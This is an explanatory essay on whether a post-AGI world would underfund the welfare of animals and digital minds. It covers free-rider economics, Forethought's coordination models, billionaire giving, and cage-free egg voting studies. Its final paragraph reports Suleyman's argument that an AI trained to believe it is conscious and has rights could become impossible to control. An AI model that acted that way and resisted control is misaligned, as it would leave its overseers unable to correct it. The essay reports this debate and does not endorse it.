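# Will a post-AGI world underfund the welfare of animals and digital minds?

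## What is a moral public good, and where does the worry come from?

A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, and that satisfies each of them once it exists, no matter who pays for it. An end to factory farming would be one for people troubled by the suffering of farm animals. Each person therefore has a reason to let others pay. If enough people reason this way, the good goes unfunded, even though nearly all of them would have preferred paying a share to going without it.

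Economists described the problem in the 1960s, and it has come up again in writing about a post-AGI world. In such a world, AI can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can, and the world is far richer as a result. Animals will presumably still exist, and there may also be digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Animals own nothing and cannot vote, and digital minds may well begin in the same position. The welfare of both groups could then depend on what very rich people choose to pay for, though most of those people care about them only a little.

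### Public goods and free riding

Economists call a good public if no one can be kept from benefiting and one person's benefit takes nothing away from another's. National defence is the textbook case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for bringing the theory into modern economics, though the idea is older. People free ride when they leave others to pay for a good they also value.

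Suppose that *n* people value a good equally, and that a dollar spent on it is worth *v* to each of them, while a dollar kept is worth 1. Someone deciding alone gives only if *v* is greater than 1. If all *n* agree to give a dollar each, each person gives up a dollar and gains *nv*, so the agreement is worth making whenever *v* is greater than 1/*n*. Free riding therefore does damage when *v* is between 1/*n* and 1, or between 0.001 and 1 in a group of a thousand. In that range, each person would most like to keep their dollar while the others pay, so the agreement does not hold by itself.

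When people's concern for a good is below 1/*n*, they don't want it enough to fund it even if everyone shares the cost, so there is no free-rider problem. Anyone who claims that free riding leaves animal welfare underfunded therefore has to show that people's concern for animals is above 1/*n*, and not merely that they give little.

### What makes a public good a moral one

The current definition of a moral public good comes from Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI could go well or badly. A moral public good is something people want to exist even though they get no personal benefit from it, whereas they do benefit personally from an ordinary public good such as defence. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor admit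 that the line is fuzzy, because someone may want to prevent human extinction both to avoid dying and out of concern for future generations.

Providers of some ordinary public goods can get around free riding by withholding part of the benefit from people who don't pay. For example, harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, because a ship had to dock and pay to get the full use of the light. But nobody can charge people for the mere fact that hens no longer live in cages.

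Forethought classes the pleasure of having helped, or "warm glow", as a private good, since only the people who gave can enjoy it. Donors who want this glow also behave differently from donors who care only about the total a cause receives. *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr, 1982) shows that when the state starts funding a cause, donors who care only about the total cut their gifts by exactly a dollar for every dollar the state transfers, so the cause gains nothing until private giving has fallen to zero. Donors who give partly for the glow don't get it from paying taxes, so they would not cut their gifts dollar for dollar.

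In the 2026 note, "underfunded" means funded below the level at which total benefits equal total costs. Economists usually call spending too low if one more dollar would bring the people who care about animals, taken together, more than a dollar's worth of benefit. Both definitions count only benefits to those people, so an animal's own interests count only as far as people value them. People could therefore pay for exactly as much animal welfare as they jointly want and still leave most animals badly off. Someone who thinks animals' interests count in their own right would still call animal welfare underfunded in that case, but better coordination among people would not help.

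### From Friedman to Christiano

Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman. The economist Gordon Tullock did the same long before in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Income Redistribution* (1981), which credited Friedman with first explaining why a government should organise giving that the givers themselves want.

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, thought private charity was in many ways the best remedy for poverty, but he saw a problem with relying on it. The sight of poverty distressed him, so he benefited from its relief, but he wrote that "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". He called this a neighborhood effect (economists now usually say externality). People might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but Friedman doubted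 that it could in a large, impersonal one. He accepted this argument as grounds for a tax-funded floor under everybody's standard of living, though he regretted having to replace voluntary action with compulsion.

Seven years later, Hochman and Rodgers (1969) gave this idea a formal model in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Up to a point, then, moving money from Mutt to Jeff leaves both better off, so one can argue for redistribution without weighing one man's gain against another's loss. With only two people, Mutt would probably just give. With many Mutts, each may wait for the others to give, and Hochman and Rodgers suggested in a footnote that this temptation may be the reason for having government at all. They assumed the problem was solved, without showing how, and asked what taxes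 people would then choose to impose on themselves. In one case, five people earn from $1,000 to $5,000, and each wants $100 to go to everyone poorer than he is. The result is a flat tax of 10% on income above $1,000.

Their colleague James Buchanan at first offered an even broader argument for redistribution than theirs, but by the mid-1970s he had largely rejected his earlier approach (Kuehn 2022, *The Hardest of All the Problems*).

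Tullock's doubt bears most on animals. He accepted that people tax themselves out of charity, but thought this a relatively minor reason for government transfers, and believed most of the money goes to groups that want it and know how to get it. He contrasted this with foreign aid. An international commission under Willy Brandt had recently described the misery of poor countries at length and proposed that rich countries transfer 0.7% of their income to them by 1985 and 1% by 2000. Tullock saw no real prospect of even that much. If he was right, the size of modern welfare states is weak evidence of how a democracy treats those who cannot press a claim on it, and animals are at least as badly placed to do so as the foreign poor.

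The AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "moral public good" in *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020), where he imagined a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble.

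Suppose a noble cares about a million peasants together as much as he cares about himself, so each peasant's welfare counts a millionth as much to him as his own. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, so he values giving one away at 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01, of what it is worth to him to keep, and he keeps it. But if all thousand nobles give a coin each, each noble loses one coin and the peasants receive 1,000, which he values as much as 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 coins of his own. Each noble would therefore vote for a tax that made them all give, even though none would give alone.

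The gain shrinks as the peasants get richer. On these figures, a noble does best under a tax of about 45%, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes. Christiano is right that the nobles would prefer a 90% tax to none, but they would prefer it only slightly. He took the argument to support redistribution of roughly 30 to 70%, not equalizing all incomes.

He was arguing against the libertarian claim, which he found in David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, that if nearly everyone wants the hungry fed, someone will feed them voluntarily and the state isn't needed. The kingdom example is a counterexample to that general claim, since everybody in it wants the poor helped and nobody helps. But the example assumes that all the nobles are alike. In a real population, some people care far more than others and will give on their own, so we should expect too little funding, but rarely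 none.

Christiano also doubted that fixed weights describe how people think. Someone who valued every stranger's good at a constant fraction of his own would have to either care about himself more than ten million times as much as about a stranger, in which case almost no donation would make sense, or care so much about humanity as a whole that he would gladly give up his own future to make everyone's life slightly better. Most people fit neither description and give small sums, much as they would for a local park. He thought states should also fund existential risk reduction, ecological preservation, the arts and sciences, and improvements in animal welfare on these grounds.

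### How the problem reached the post-AGI world

The more recent discussion began with a broader question in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill start from the premise that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value the future could have, and ask how people might reach one. One way is for most people with power to converge on the right moral view and act on it. Failing that, a minority might do so and trade with everyone else.

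They think people are unlikely to converge on the same moral views. People agree today that health and wealth are good, but those are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may break down once technology lets everyone pursue exactly what they ultimately value. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem alien to most people and fail to motivate them. Without such truths, there is no obvious reason for different people to reach the same views on reflection. Past moral progress is also a poor guide, because much of it came from oppressed groups who organised and argued on their own behalf. Chickens, which humans slaughter at a rate of some 200 million a day, can do neither, and engineers could design digital minds never to complain, even in a kind of servitude that is bad for them.

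So Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. For example, even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, the minority who do care could pay the rest to improve it, provided that the improvement is cheap. Their hope is guarded, though. In a summary of their Forethought essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will achieve something like 5 to 10% of its possible value in expectation.

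The term "moral public good" does not occur in the main text of the 2025 essay. In the essay's bargain over digital welfare, a few people who care a great deal buy concessions from the many who don't, whereas in Christiano's kingdom everybody cares but nobody cares enough to pay alone. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor took up the second case in Forethought's 2026 note, where they credit Christiano with the term and add a model of people who divide their wealth between things that only they value and something that everyone values a little. The change matters because the 2025 essay offers a pessimistic view of trade between people who always want more of their own favourite thing, while the 2026 note finds the largest gains from cooperation among these people, so long as they also share some lesser goal.

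The worry about underfunding comes from applying the note's argument to beings who depend on others' mild goodwill. The note mentions factory farming and animal welfare as examples of a general problem, but it is mostly about what people will do with distant galaxies. Neither text forecasts how much money animals or digital minds will get.

### What "funding welfare" can mean

A person who wants hens to fare better could try to get cages removed from farms, pay for a sanctuary or, given the means, create new creatures and ensure that their lives go well. Forethought's examples of moral public goods cover this range, from ending factory farming to creating whole civilisations of flourishing beings, but they require very different amounts of money.

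When other people's activity causes the harm, a ban can end it with little public spending. Producers bear the cost of changing their methods, and customers pay higher prices. Because the ban applies to everyone, nobody can enjoy the result while still buying the banned product.

The alternative is to pay people to stop, but this has problems. Forethought's 2025 essay gives the example of buying a caged bird to set it free, after which the seller can catch another. Payment may also invite extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Alice, who is indifferent to animals, threatening to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources. An enforceable ban on mistreatment would remove that threat, though Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure that any legal system could reliably prevent such threats.

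Rules also cost money, because someone has to campaign for them and pay inspectors, and funding that work is itself a public good. Rules need a government to back them, whereas a donor alone can fund a sanctuary. Rules for digital minds would be harder still to enforce if designers had made the minds never complain, because an inspector could then learn little from the absence of complaints.

Care costs money. Rescued animals need food and vets for as long as they live, and a digital mind that no longer earns enough to support itself still needs a computer to run on. Free riding is most obvious here because every donor would be just as content if another donor paid.

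A prohibition could do even less to create flourishing beings. Creating them takes resources and has no natural stopping point, and it is the case that best fits the 2026 model. It is also the case people are least likely to agree on, since many who would welcome an end to cruelty have no desire to fill space with happy beings.

Spending alone is therefore a poor measure of how a society treats animals or digital minds. A country that has outlawed cruel farms might spend almost nothing on animal protection, and its animals could be far better off than those in a country with cruel farms and well-funded sanctuaries.

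## Would the wealth created by AGI close the gap?

The wealth created by AGI might close the gap, because very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves. A second home adds less to someone's life than the first, and a tenth adds very little, but helping a thousandth hen does as much good as helping the first. So anyone who cares even slightly about others should, once rich enough, spend nearly all further money on them. Forethought, which made this argument in a 2025 essay, expects the people who steer a post-AGI world to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. If that much wealth makes everyone generous, it hardly matters that each of them would prefer someone else to pay.

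The argument assumes that selfish spending has diminishing returns, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. It also assumes that the returns to altruistic spending diminish more slowly or are linear, so that twice as much is always worth twice as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that most of the money will eventually go to whatever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, but they doubt that these will be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself exactly twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized art than a rival, who can always respond by spending more too. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people will probably spend a larger share of their resources altruistically than they do now, but not necessarily most of them.

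### What rich people give now

Their other reply is that today's billionaires, who can already buy almost anything, give away fairly little. Forethought put billionaires' total wealth at $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and their giving at about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. A footnote explains the rough estimate of giving. People worth more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they give $40–50 billion if they give the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group.

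The 6% figure may also understate how generous billionaires are, because they reinvest most of their income. Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20 to 50% of their spending. Some of the reinvested money may go to charity later, which would support the hopeful argument.

More recent figures show growth in both billionaire wealth and giving by the largest donors. Forbes counted $20.1 trillion of billionaire wealth in March 2026, according to Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428* (2026), so $50 billion would now be only 5% of a 5% return on that wealth. The 50 biggest American donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Philanthropy 50* (2026), compared with the figure of about $16 billion for 2024 that Forethought used. Total American giving reached a record in 2025, but Fortune (2026) noted that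 it grew far more slowly than billionaires' wealth, which rose 16%.

Promises to give later have a mixed record. Signers of the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, promise to give away at least half their fortunes during their lives or in their wills. Fortune (2025) reported that nine of the 256 signers had done so. Most of the others still have time, but the original 57 American signers had meanwhile become 166% richer after inflation.

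Among ordinary American households, a higher income doesn't seem to bring a higher rate of giving, though greater wealth may. *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* (Meer and Priday, 2021) used a long-running survey of families. According to The NonProfit Times' *Generosity Across Income And Wealth*, it found that households give about 2% of their income at most income levels, but that the share rises with wealth. Tax records had made poorer households look more generous than richer ones. EconoFact explains that those records cover only households that itemise their donations, and that those with low incomes are often retired people giving out of savings. The rise with wealth somewhat supports the hopeful argument, since people in a post-AGI world would presumably live off wealth and not wages.

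In richer countries, by contrast, people give a smaller share of their income. The Charities Aid Foundation (2025) found that people give 0.7% in high-income countries and 1.45% in low-income ones. But people in rich countries also pay for more poor relief through their taxes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how wealth alone affects giving.

People who get rich from AI may be more generous than other billionaires. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. That comes to $112 billion at the listing price, more than double Forethought's estimate of what all the world's billionaires give in a year. But Anthropic described the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not decided who will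 get the money or when. Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Nobody knows yet how much of this will go to animals or digital minds.

### Ten billion people and a hundred trillion dollars

Today's billionaires can't buy a galaxy or a thousand copies of themselves, so their habits are weak evidence about people who could. Forethought's 2026 note models such people. They can spend money on three things. Basics, such as food and shelter, have steeply diminishing returns. An idiosyncratic good is one that only its buyer values, such as simulated copies of the buyer. A consensus good is one that everyone in the group values at least a little, such as new civilisations full of flourishing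 beings. If *x* is what a person spends on basics, *y* is what they spend on copies of themselves, and *g* is what everybody together spends on the consensus good, that person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Suppose there are 10 billion people and $100 trillion. If *x* dollars have already been spent on basics, the next dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√*x*), which starts high and falls as *x* grows. A dollar spent on copies is always worth 0.025, and a dollar spent on the consensus good is worth one five-billionth as much.

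Suppose one ruler owns everything. Basics are the best buy until 1/(2√*x*) falls to 0.025, at *x* = $400, so the ruler spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies. If 10 billion people share the money equally instead, each has $10,000 and, by the same reasoning, spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies.

Now suppose they all agree to match each other, so that when one person gives a dollar, everyone does. Giving a dollar then adds $10 billion to the consensus good, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person. That is twice as much as a dollar of copies, so nobody buys copies any more. Each person spends $100 on basics, after which giving is worth more, and gives the remaining $9,900.

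| Who decides | Basics | Copies of oneself | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought doesn't go further, but the same figures imply that coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. A free rider who kept their $10,000 would get about 755.

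Extra wealth doesn't increase spending on the consensus good in this example. If everyone became a million times richer, people acting alone would still buy $400 of basics and spend the rest on copies.

Even if nobody could buy copies, people acting alone would give nothing until each had spent $10²² on basics, a hundred million times the wealth of the whole imagined world. Only then would another dollar of basics be worth less to them than a dollar given away. With coordination, the threshold is $100. The result depends heavily on how fast selfish wants fade. If the value of basics grew with the logarithm of the amount spent on them instead of its square root, people acting alone would start giving at $200 billion.

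The model also assumes that everybody values the consensus good. If only a fraction *f* of people do, and only they contribute, a dollar given under the agreement is worth 0.05*f* to each of them. That beats the 0.025 they get from copies only if *f* is more than one half. Funding for the consensus good jumps from nothing to about $48 trillion as *f* rises past one half.

The 1/*n* threshold applies again, so the number of contributors has to exceed the ratio of the value of a dollar of copies to the value of a dollar of the consensus good. Here that ratio is five billion. If it were a million, about a million contributors, or one person in 10,000, would be enough. But they could give only their own money, which would be 0.01% of the total if everyone had an equal share.

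Forethought tentatively finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. It bases its advice to spread power across thousands, millions or even billions of people on these guesses. If only a handful of people own everything, they can't multiply each other's gifts by enough to make giving worthwhile.

Coordination won't necessarily fund what most people value, either. Forethought gives the example of a world of 10 billion people, a billion of whom are nationalists of the same country. They value a dollar of benefit to their nation at 0.01 and a dollar of the consensus good at 0.0001. An agreement among the nationalists to fund their nation makes each dollar worth 10 million to them, whereas an agreement among all of humanity to fund the consensus good makes it worth only 1 million, so they would rather fund the nation. Similarly, people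 might pool their money to create happy humans, even if non-human minds could flourish more on the same resources. Animals or digital minds would get the $99 trillion only if their welfare won out over every other cause that people could agree to fund.

### What changes if selfish wants fade

These all-or-nothing results come from linear preferences. Forethought also gives formulas for people who get diminishing returns from both goods, in which case the consensus good nearly always gets some funding. To illustrate the choice between personal and shared spending with numbers that are not from the note, suppose 10,000 people have equal wealth and a utility of √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is now everything a person spends on themselves.

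One ruler with these preferences would divide the money so that a further dollar was worth the same whether spent privately or on the consensus good. This happens when *g* is 1% of *x*, so the consensus good gets about 1% of the money. When 10,000 people act separately, each of them also wants *g* to be 1% of their own *x*. But *g* is the total they all give, so nobody wants to add more once that total reaches 1% of what a single person spends privately, and the consensus good gets only about 0.0001% of the money. With coordination, each dollar a person gives brings in $10,000, and the share rises to 99%.

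None of these three calculations depends on total wealth. A world a million times richer would divide its money in the same way, because in all three, selfish and moral wants weaken at the same rate as people get richer. Greater wealth raises the share spent on moral wants only if selfish wants weaken faster.

In this model, spreading power among people who can't coordinate reduces funding for the consensus good. A single ruler funds it about 10,000 times as well as a crowd of 10,000 does, because one person's private wants are much easier to satisfy. In all the cases Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on consensus goods, while spreading power sometimes did. This is only weak support for dictatorship, because the result depends on assuming that the ruler cares about the good. A real ruler might not care about animals at all, and then nobody else would have the money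 to help them.

People might also reach a point where they want nothing more for themselves. In another of Forethought's examples, utility is min(1, *x*) + *kg*, where *x* is private spending, *g* is total spending on the good, and *k* is between 0 and 1, so nobody gains from spending more than one unit on themselves. A ruler who owns *B* units keeps one and gives *B* − 1. If *N* people share the wealth and *Nk* is less than 1, each of them keeps one unit even when they coordinate, and the good gets *B* − *N*. With 1,000 people and 10,000 units, the ruler gives 9,999 and the people give 9,000 in total.

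With a million units, the two amounts are nearly the same, at 999,999 and 999,000. The 1,000 people would also give as much without coordinating, because they have nothing else to spend the money on. If people are like this, the hopeful argument is right that enough wealth closes the gap by itself.

People might instead set aside a fixed share of their money for moral causes, however much good it does. Forethought gets this result by treating a person as two selves who bargain over the budget, one caring only about the idiosyncratic good and the other only about the consensus good. If returns diminish in the same way for both selves, their split of the money doesn't depend on how rich the person is or what the good costs. Coordination then doesn't change the split, because it only makes the good cheaper, and how widely people share power doesn't change it either.

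However, the moral share does grow with wealth if the selfish self has diminishing returns and the moral self has linear preferences. Forethought also points out that the moral self in this bargain values only what this person gives, not the total everyone gives, so the good is no longer really a public one. Such people resemble donors who give for the warm glow, and they have no reason to free ride.

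### Which preferences should we expect?

Forethought thinks linear preferences, under which each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, are reasonably likely. Very rich people will quickly satisfy their other wants, so they will spend most of their money on any linear ones they have. People with diminishing returns may also end up owning little, because they would rather hold safe resources near Earth than gamble on distant ones that aliens may already occupy. That would leave most of space to people willing to take the risk.

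In a footnote, Forethought also gives two philosophical arguments for treating value as linear. The first is that the value of doing good today shouldn't depend on how much good exists in far galaxies or existed in the distant past. Given some standard technical axioms, that is true only if value is linear in the number of people at a given level of wellbeing. The second is that even someone who thinks there are diminishing returns to the total amount of good in the universe should act almost as if returns were linear, since any one person can change only a tiny part of that total.

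Both philosophical arguments concern moral value. They give nobody a reason to want ever more copies of themselves, and if moral preferences are linear while selfish ones fade, the hopeful argument's assumptions hold. The point about risk favours people with linear preferences, whether generous or selfish. So the pessimistic result depends on whether many people will have selfish or ideological wants that never fade. Competition for rank is a familiar example. Forethought has shown that such wants are coherent, but has little evidence that they will be common.

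How people give today fits neither side well. Forethought observes that people who learn that some charities do huge amounts of good per dollar very rarely respond by spending less on themselves and giving more. This is a serious problem for the $99 trillion result, which depends entirely on people giving more when doing good costs less. If future people respond as today's donors do, they could all agree to match each other's gifts and still give no more than before.

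Forethought offers this as a general observation, not an experimental result, and there are other possible explanations. Donors may not believe what they hear about the charities. Someone with linear preferences who values a private dollar five billion times as much as a moral one would also ignore a charity that was only a hundred times better than the rest. But that person would give nothing to any charity, whereas 61% of people worldwide gave something in 2025, according to IDIS's *Global generosity ranking reveals factors that drive giving across different countries* (2026). People who give a little, and hardly change the amount when each dollar does more good, seem more likely to be setting aside a fixed share of their money.

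One possible exception is a scheme at Anthropic in which the company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. Canelakes reported that about half of the staff have joined, though nobody can tell how many would have pledged without the match. People may also respond more to such offers when deciding what everyone should pay than when choosing a charity alone.

If giving stays at a fixed share of wealth, a world a thousand times richer would give a thousand times as much. That could be plenty for farm animals, whose numbers need not grow with the economy. It would help digital minds much less if people create more of them as computing power grows, because the money for each mind might not rise at all.

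## Do people care enough about animals and digital minds, and is free riding what holds funding back?

All these calculations assume that people care at least a little. For animals, there is some evidence from a decision involving real money. In November 2018, Californians passed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens starting in 2022. More than 60% voted for it, although most of the eggs they bought came from caged hens and shops already sold cage-free eggs for about a dollar more a dozen. Economists use the term "vote-buy gap" for the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who avoid buying it.

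Free riding could explain the gap, because a shopper who pays the extra dollar helps very few hens, while a ban helps them all and makes everyone else pay too. But voters may also have misunderstood what they were buying, or enjoyed casting a kind vote that cost them nothing.

### What Californians bought and what they voted for

*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) models the free-riding explanation. Each dozen eggs from caged hens bothers a person by an amount λ, whoever buys it, and λ varies between people. A shopper who switches to cage-free eggs removes one such dozen, so she switches only if λ is greater than the extra price. If *N* other people each buy a dozen caged eggs, a ban removes 1 + *N* dozen, so a voter supports it if λ(1 + *N*) is greater than the extra price. When *N* is in the millions, almost anyone who cares at all should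 vote yes, but most of them should keep buying caged eggs until the ban takes effect, because their λ is more than 1/(1 + *N*) of the extra price but less than the full extra price.

Vukina and his coauthors then matched votes in 18,837 precincts to egg sales in nearby shops. On average, 62% of voters supported the ban and 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free, a gap of 47 percentage points. The model predicts a wider gap where the premium for cage-free eggs is higher, and a narrower one where more people don't care about hens at all. They used the share of voters registered with right-leaning parties as a proxy for not caring. Both predictions held. The gap was about 11 points narrower where that share was 19 points higher, which is a typical difference between precincts. A typical difference in the premium changed the gap by only about one point.

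Neither result is strong evidence of free riding, because other explanations would also predict them. A higher price deters shoppers whatever their reasons for voting, and conservative precincts might well vote against new farm rules for reasons unrelated to hens. A more distinctive prediction of free riding is that the gap grows with the number of people the vote binds, but as Vukina and colleagues acknowledge, a single statewide vote can't test this.

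An earlier laboratory experiment did test this prediction, which failed. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, offered people real snacks for real money. They could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for everyone in their group, and if the ban passed, they chose again. In the control condition, about 80% of the people who had picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. The gap between votes and purchases therefore can't arise only because some voters, such as vegans, don't buy eggs.

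In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, his account of the experiment, Lusk reports that the gap was larger in groups of about five people than in groups of about fifty. If free riding had caused the gap, it should have been larger in the groups of fifty.

That is evidence against free riding, but weaker than it might seem. In the 2025 model, the gap is proportional to *N*/(1 + *N*). If everyone else in the group buys the caged-egg cookie, this fraction is 0.80 in a group of five and 0.98 in a group of fifty, so the gap should be only about a fifth larger in the bigger group. Free riding already has most of its effect in a group of five, and an experiment could easily miss so small a difference.

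Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, measured the gap in dollars. He estimated from shop sales that the median Californian would pay 11 cents extra for a cage-free dozen when acting alone, while shops charged $1.06 extra. He then estimated the ban's yearly cost to a buyer of caged eggs in each of 19,061 precincts, and how much support fell as that cost rose. A simple comparison found no effect, perhaps because people who like premium food pay more for eggs and also sympathise with hens. To address this, Woolley used only the price differences that came from how heavily supermarket chains stocked cage-free eggs in their other stores, and found that higher costs reduced the yes vote.

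Woolley used how strongly votes responded to cost to estimate what the ban was worth to people. The median voter valued it at about $20 a year, of which $17 was for a change in hens' lives that no one could bring about through their own purchases. Under the model, 64% of Californians would gain from the ban, and 63% of voters supported it. The $17 is only a rough number because the dissertation gives two slightly different figures for how strongly votes responded to cost.

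Even so, it shows how little concern a yes vote requires. Californians eat about a billion dozen eggs a year, and by Woolley's count 70% came from caged hens. If someone would pay $17 to convert all 700 million dozen to cage-free, converting one dozen is worth about two millionths of a cent to them, so they wouldn't pay a dollar for it. But if all 40 million Californians felt the same way, converting that dozen would be worth about 97 cents to them combined.

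Converting a dozen eggs to cage-free cost 95 cents, after subtracting the 11 cents that people would pay anyway. On these figures, free riding was a real obstacle, but the ban was worth only about as much to people as it cost them. Woolley also estimates that fewer than half of those who bought caged eggs voted for the ban, assuming that every cage-free buyer did. He thinks the benefits to voters may be enough to justify the ban without counting the hens' own welfare, but the margin looks thin.

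### Ignorance, weak concern and self-image

The dissertation and the experiment differ more on the cause of the gap than on its size. Woolley counts any value that people reveal when voting but not when shopping as a public benefit. If some shoppers wrongly believed their eggs were cage-free, his $17 would include the effect of their mistake. He also says his method can't distinguish altruism from warm glow. Paul and his coauthors varied the possible causes one at a time, which is a better way to find out which ones matter, although people choosing cookies in a laboratory may not behave like voters in a state election.

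Ignorance explains part of the gap. Paul and colleagues found qualified support for the idea that people misjudge what they are buying. But even when clear labels showed which eggs were in each cookie, the share of people voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchases that were cage-free.

People might also vote yes because a single vote almost never decides the outcome, so they can vote kindly without expecting their vote to make them pay. If so, the gap should have been larger in the groups of fifty, where each vote was less likely to be decisive, but it was not. Woolley's finding that voters responded to the cost of the ban also counts against this explanation.

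Concern for animals does seem weak. After the bans in the experiment, between 22% and 43% of the people who had bought cookies bought nothing, depending on the condition, even though cage-free cookies were still available. Woolley, Carl Meyer and Zach Freitas-Groff found that only 1.3% of American households bought no animal products in a given month at the end of 2019, up from 0.5% in 2004. But weak concern is compatible with free riding, which requires that people care a little but not enough to act alone. In a survey by Norwood and colleagues, cited in the 2025 egg study, close to 20% of respondents would vote for laws on an issue but would not donate to it themselves. By contrast, a Swedish survey found no significant difference between what people would pay for cage-free eggs in a shop and what they would pay for a ban.

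One objection to Christiano's account of moral public goods is that people give to look good, if only to themselves. On this view, people who really wanted to end extreme poverty would try much harder to organise joint funding, whereas someone who wants to feel generous can give alone. The objection has some merit, but people do organise. Governments set up the World Bank and a target for foreign aid, and eleven American states have adopted 19 measures on farm animal welfare. A wish to impress others also can't explain a yes vote in a secret ballot. A wish to think well of oneself might explain it, but then we would expect people to act on that wish in shops too, and there they would pay only 11 cents.

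Paul and his coauthors were left with the possibility that people want different things as voters and as shoppers, and are more public-minded when they vote. If this is right, collective decisions would still fund more animal welfare than private ones, but for another reason. Offering to match donations might then do little, since people would still be deciding as spenders, while asking them to vote could do a lot.

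### Do people care about digital minds?

No one has yet had to vote on spending money on digital minds, so we have to rely on surveys. In 2021 the Sentience Institute, which studies how people's moral concern extends to other beings, asked 1,232 Americans about AI systems that could have feelings. About 75% agreed that such systems would deserve to be treated with respect, and 48% that they belonged in the moral circle. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) later reported from the same survey series that 38% would support legal rights for them. Support therefore fell as the commitment grew, even though respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

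People are also unsure whether such systems exist. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that of 1,099 American adults surveyed in late 2024, 17% thought some AI was already sentient, 45% thought not and 38% didn't know. Two thirds would ban the development of sentient AI. Some may want to spare it from suffering, but many are probably afraid of it, since the surveys found that people see advanced AI as a serious risk. An online panel asked the same questions showed less moral concern for AI, so the results depend partly on whom researchers ask. All of these answers are at least two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

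Questions about sentient AI in general may overstate how much people would care about any particular system. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that people are more open to AI sentience in the abstract than in concrete scenarios. It also describes the opposite error, in which people feel for machines they don't think can feel anything, as when videos of someone hitting a robot upset viewers.

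Experts expect the problem to become large. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, AI, forecasting and related subjects. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. They expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. They leaned only slightly towards thinking that digital minds' lives would be good on balance, and expected the public to badly underestimate how much was at stake. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important, but they also cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a 50% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050.

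Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic has done the most in public. In 2025 it began a research programme on the welfare of its models and published welfare assessments. It also let some of them end conversations with persistently abusive users (Roth, *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'*). In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective November 12, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models (Shanklin 2026). The company says the rule covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing (Elgan 2026, *Is AI conscious?*). These steps cost very little, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would pay if protecting digital minds became expensive.

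Others think such steps are harmful. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, believes that AI systems feel nothing. Suleyman (2026), *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argues that a system trained to think it may be conscious and may have rights could be impossible to control.

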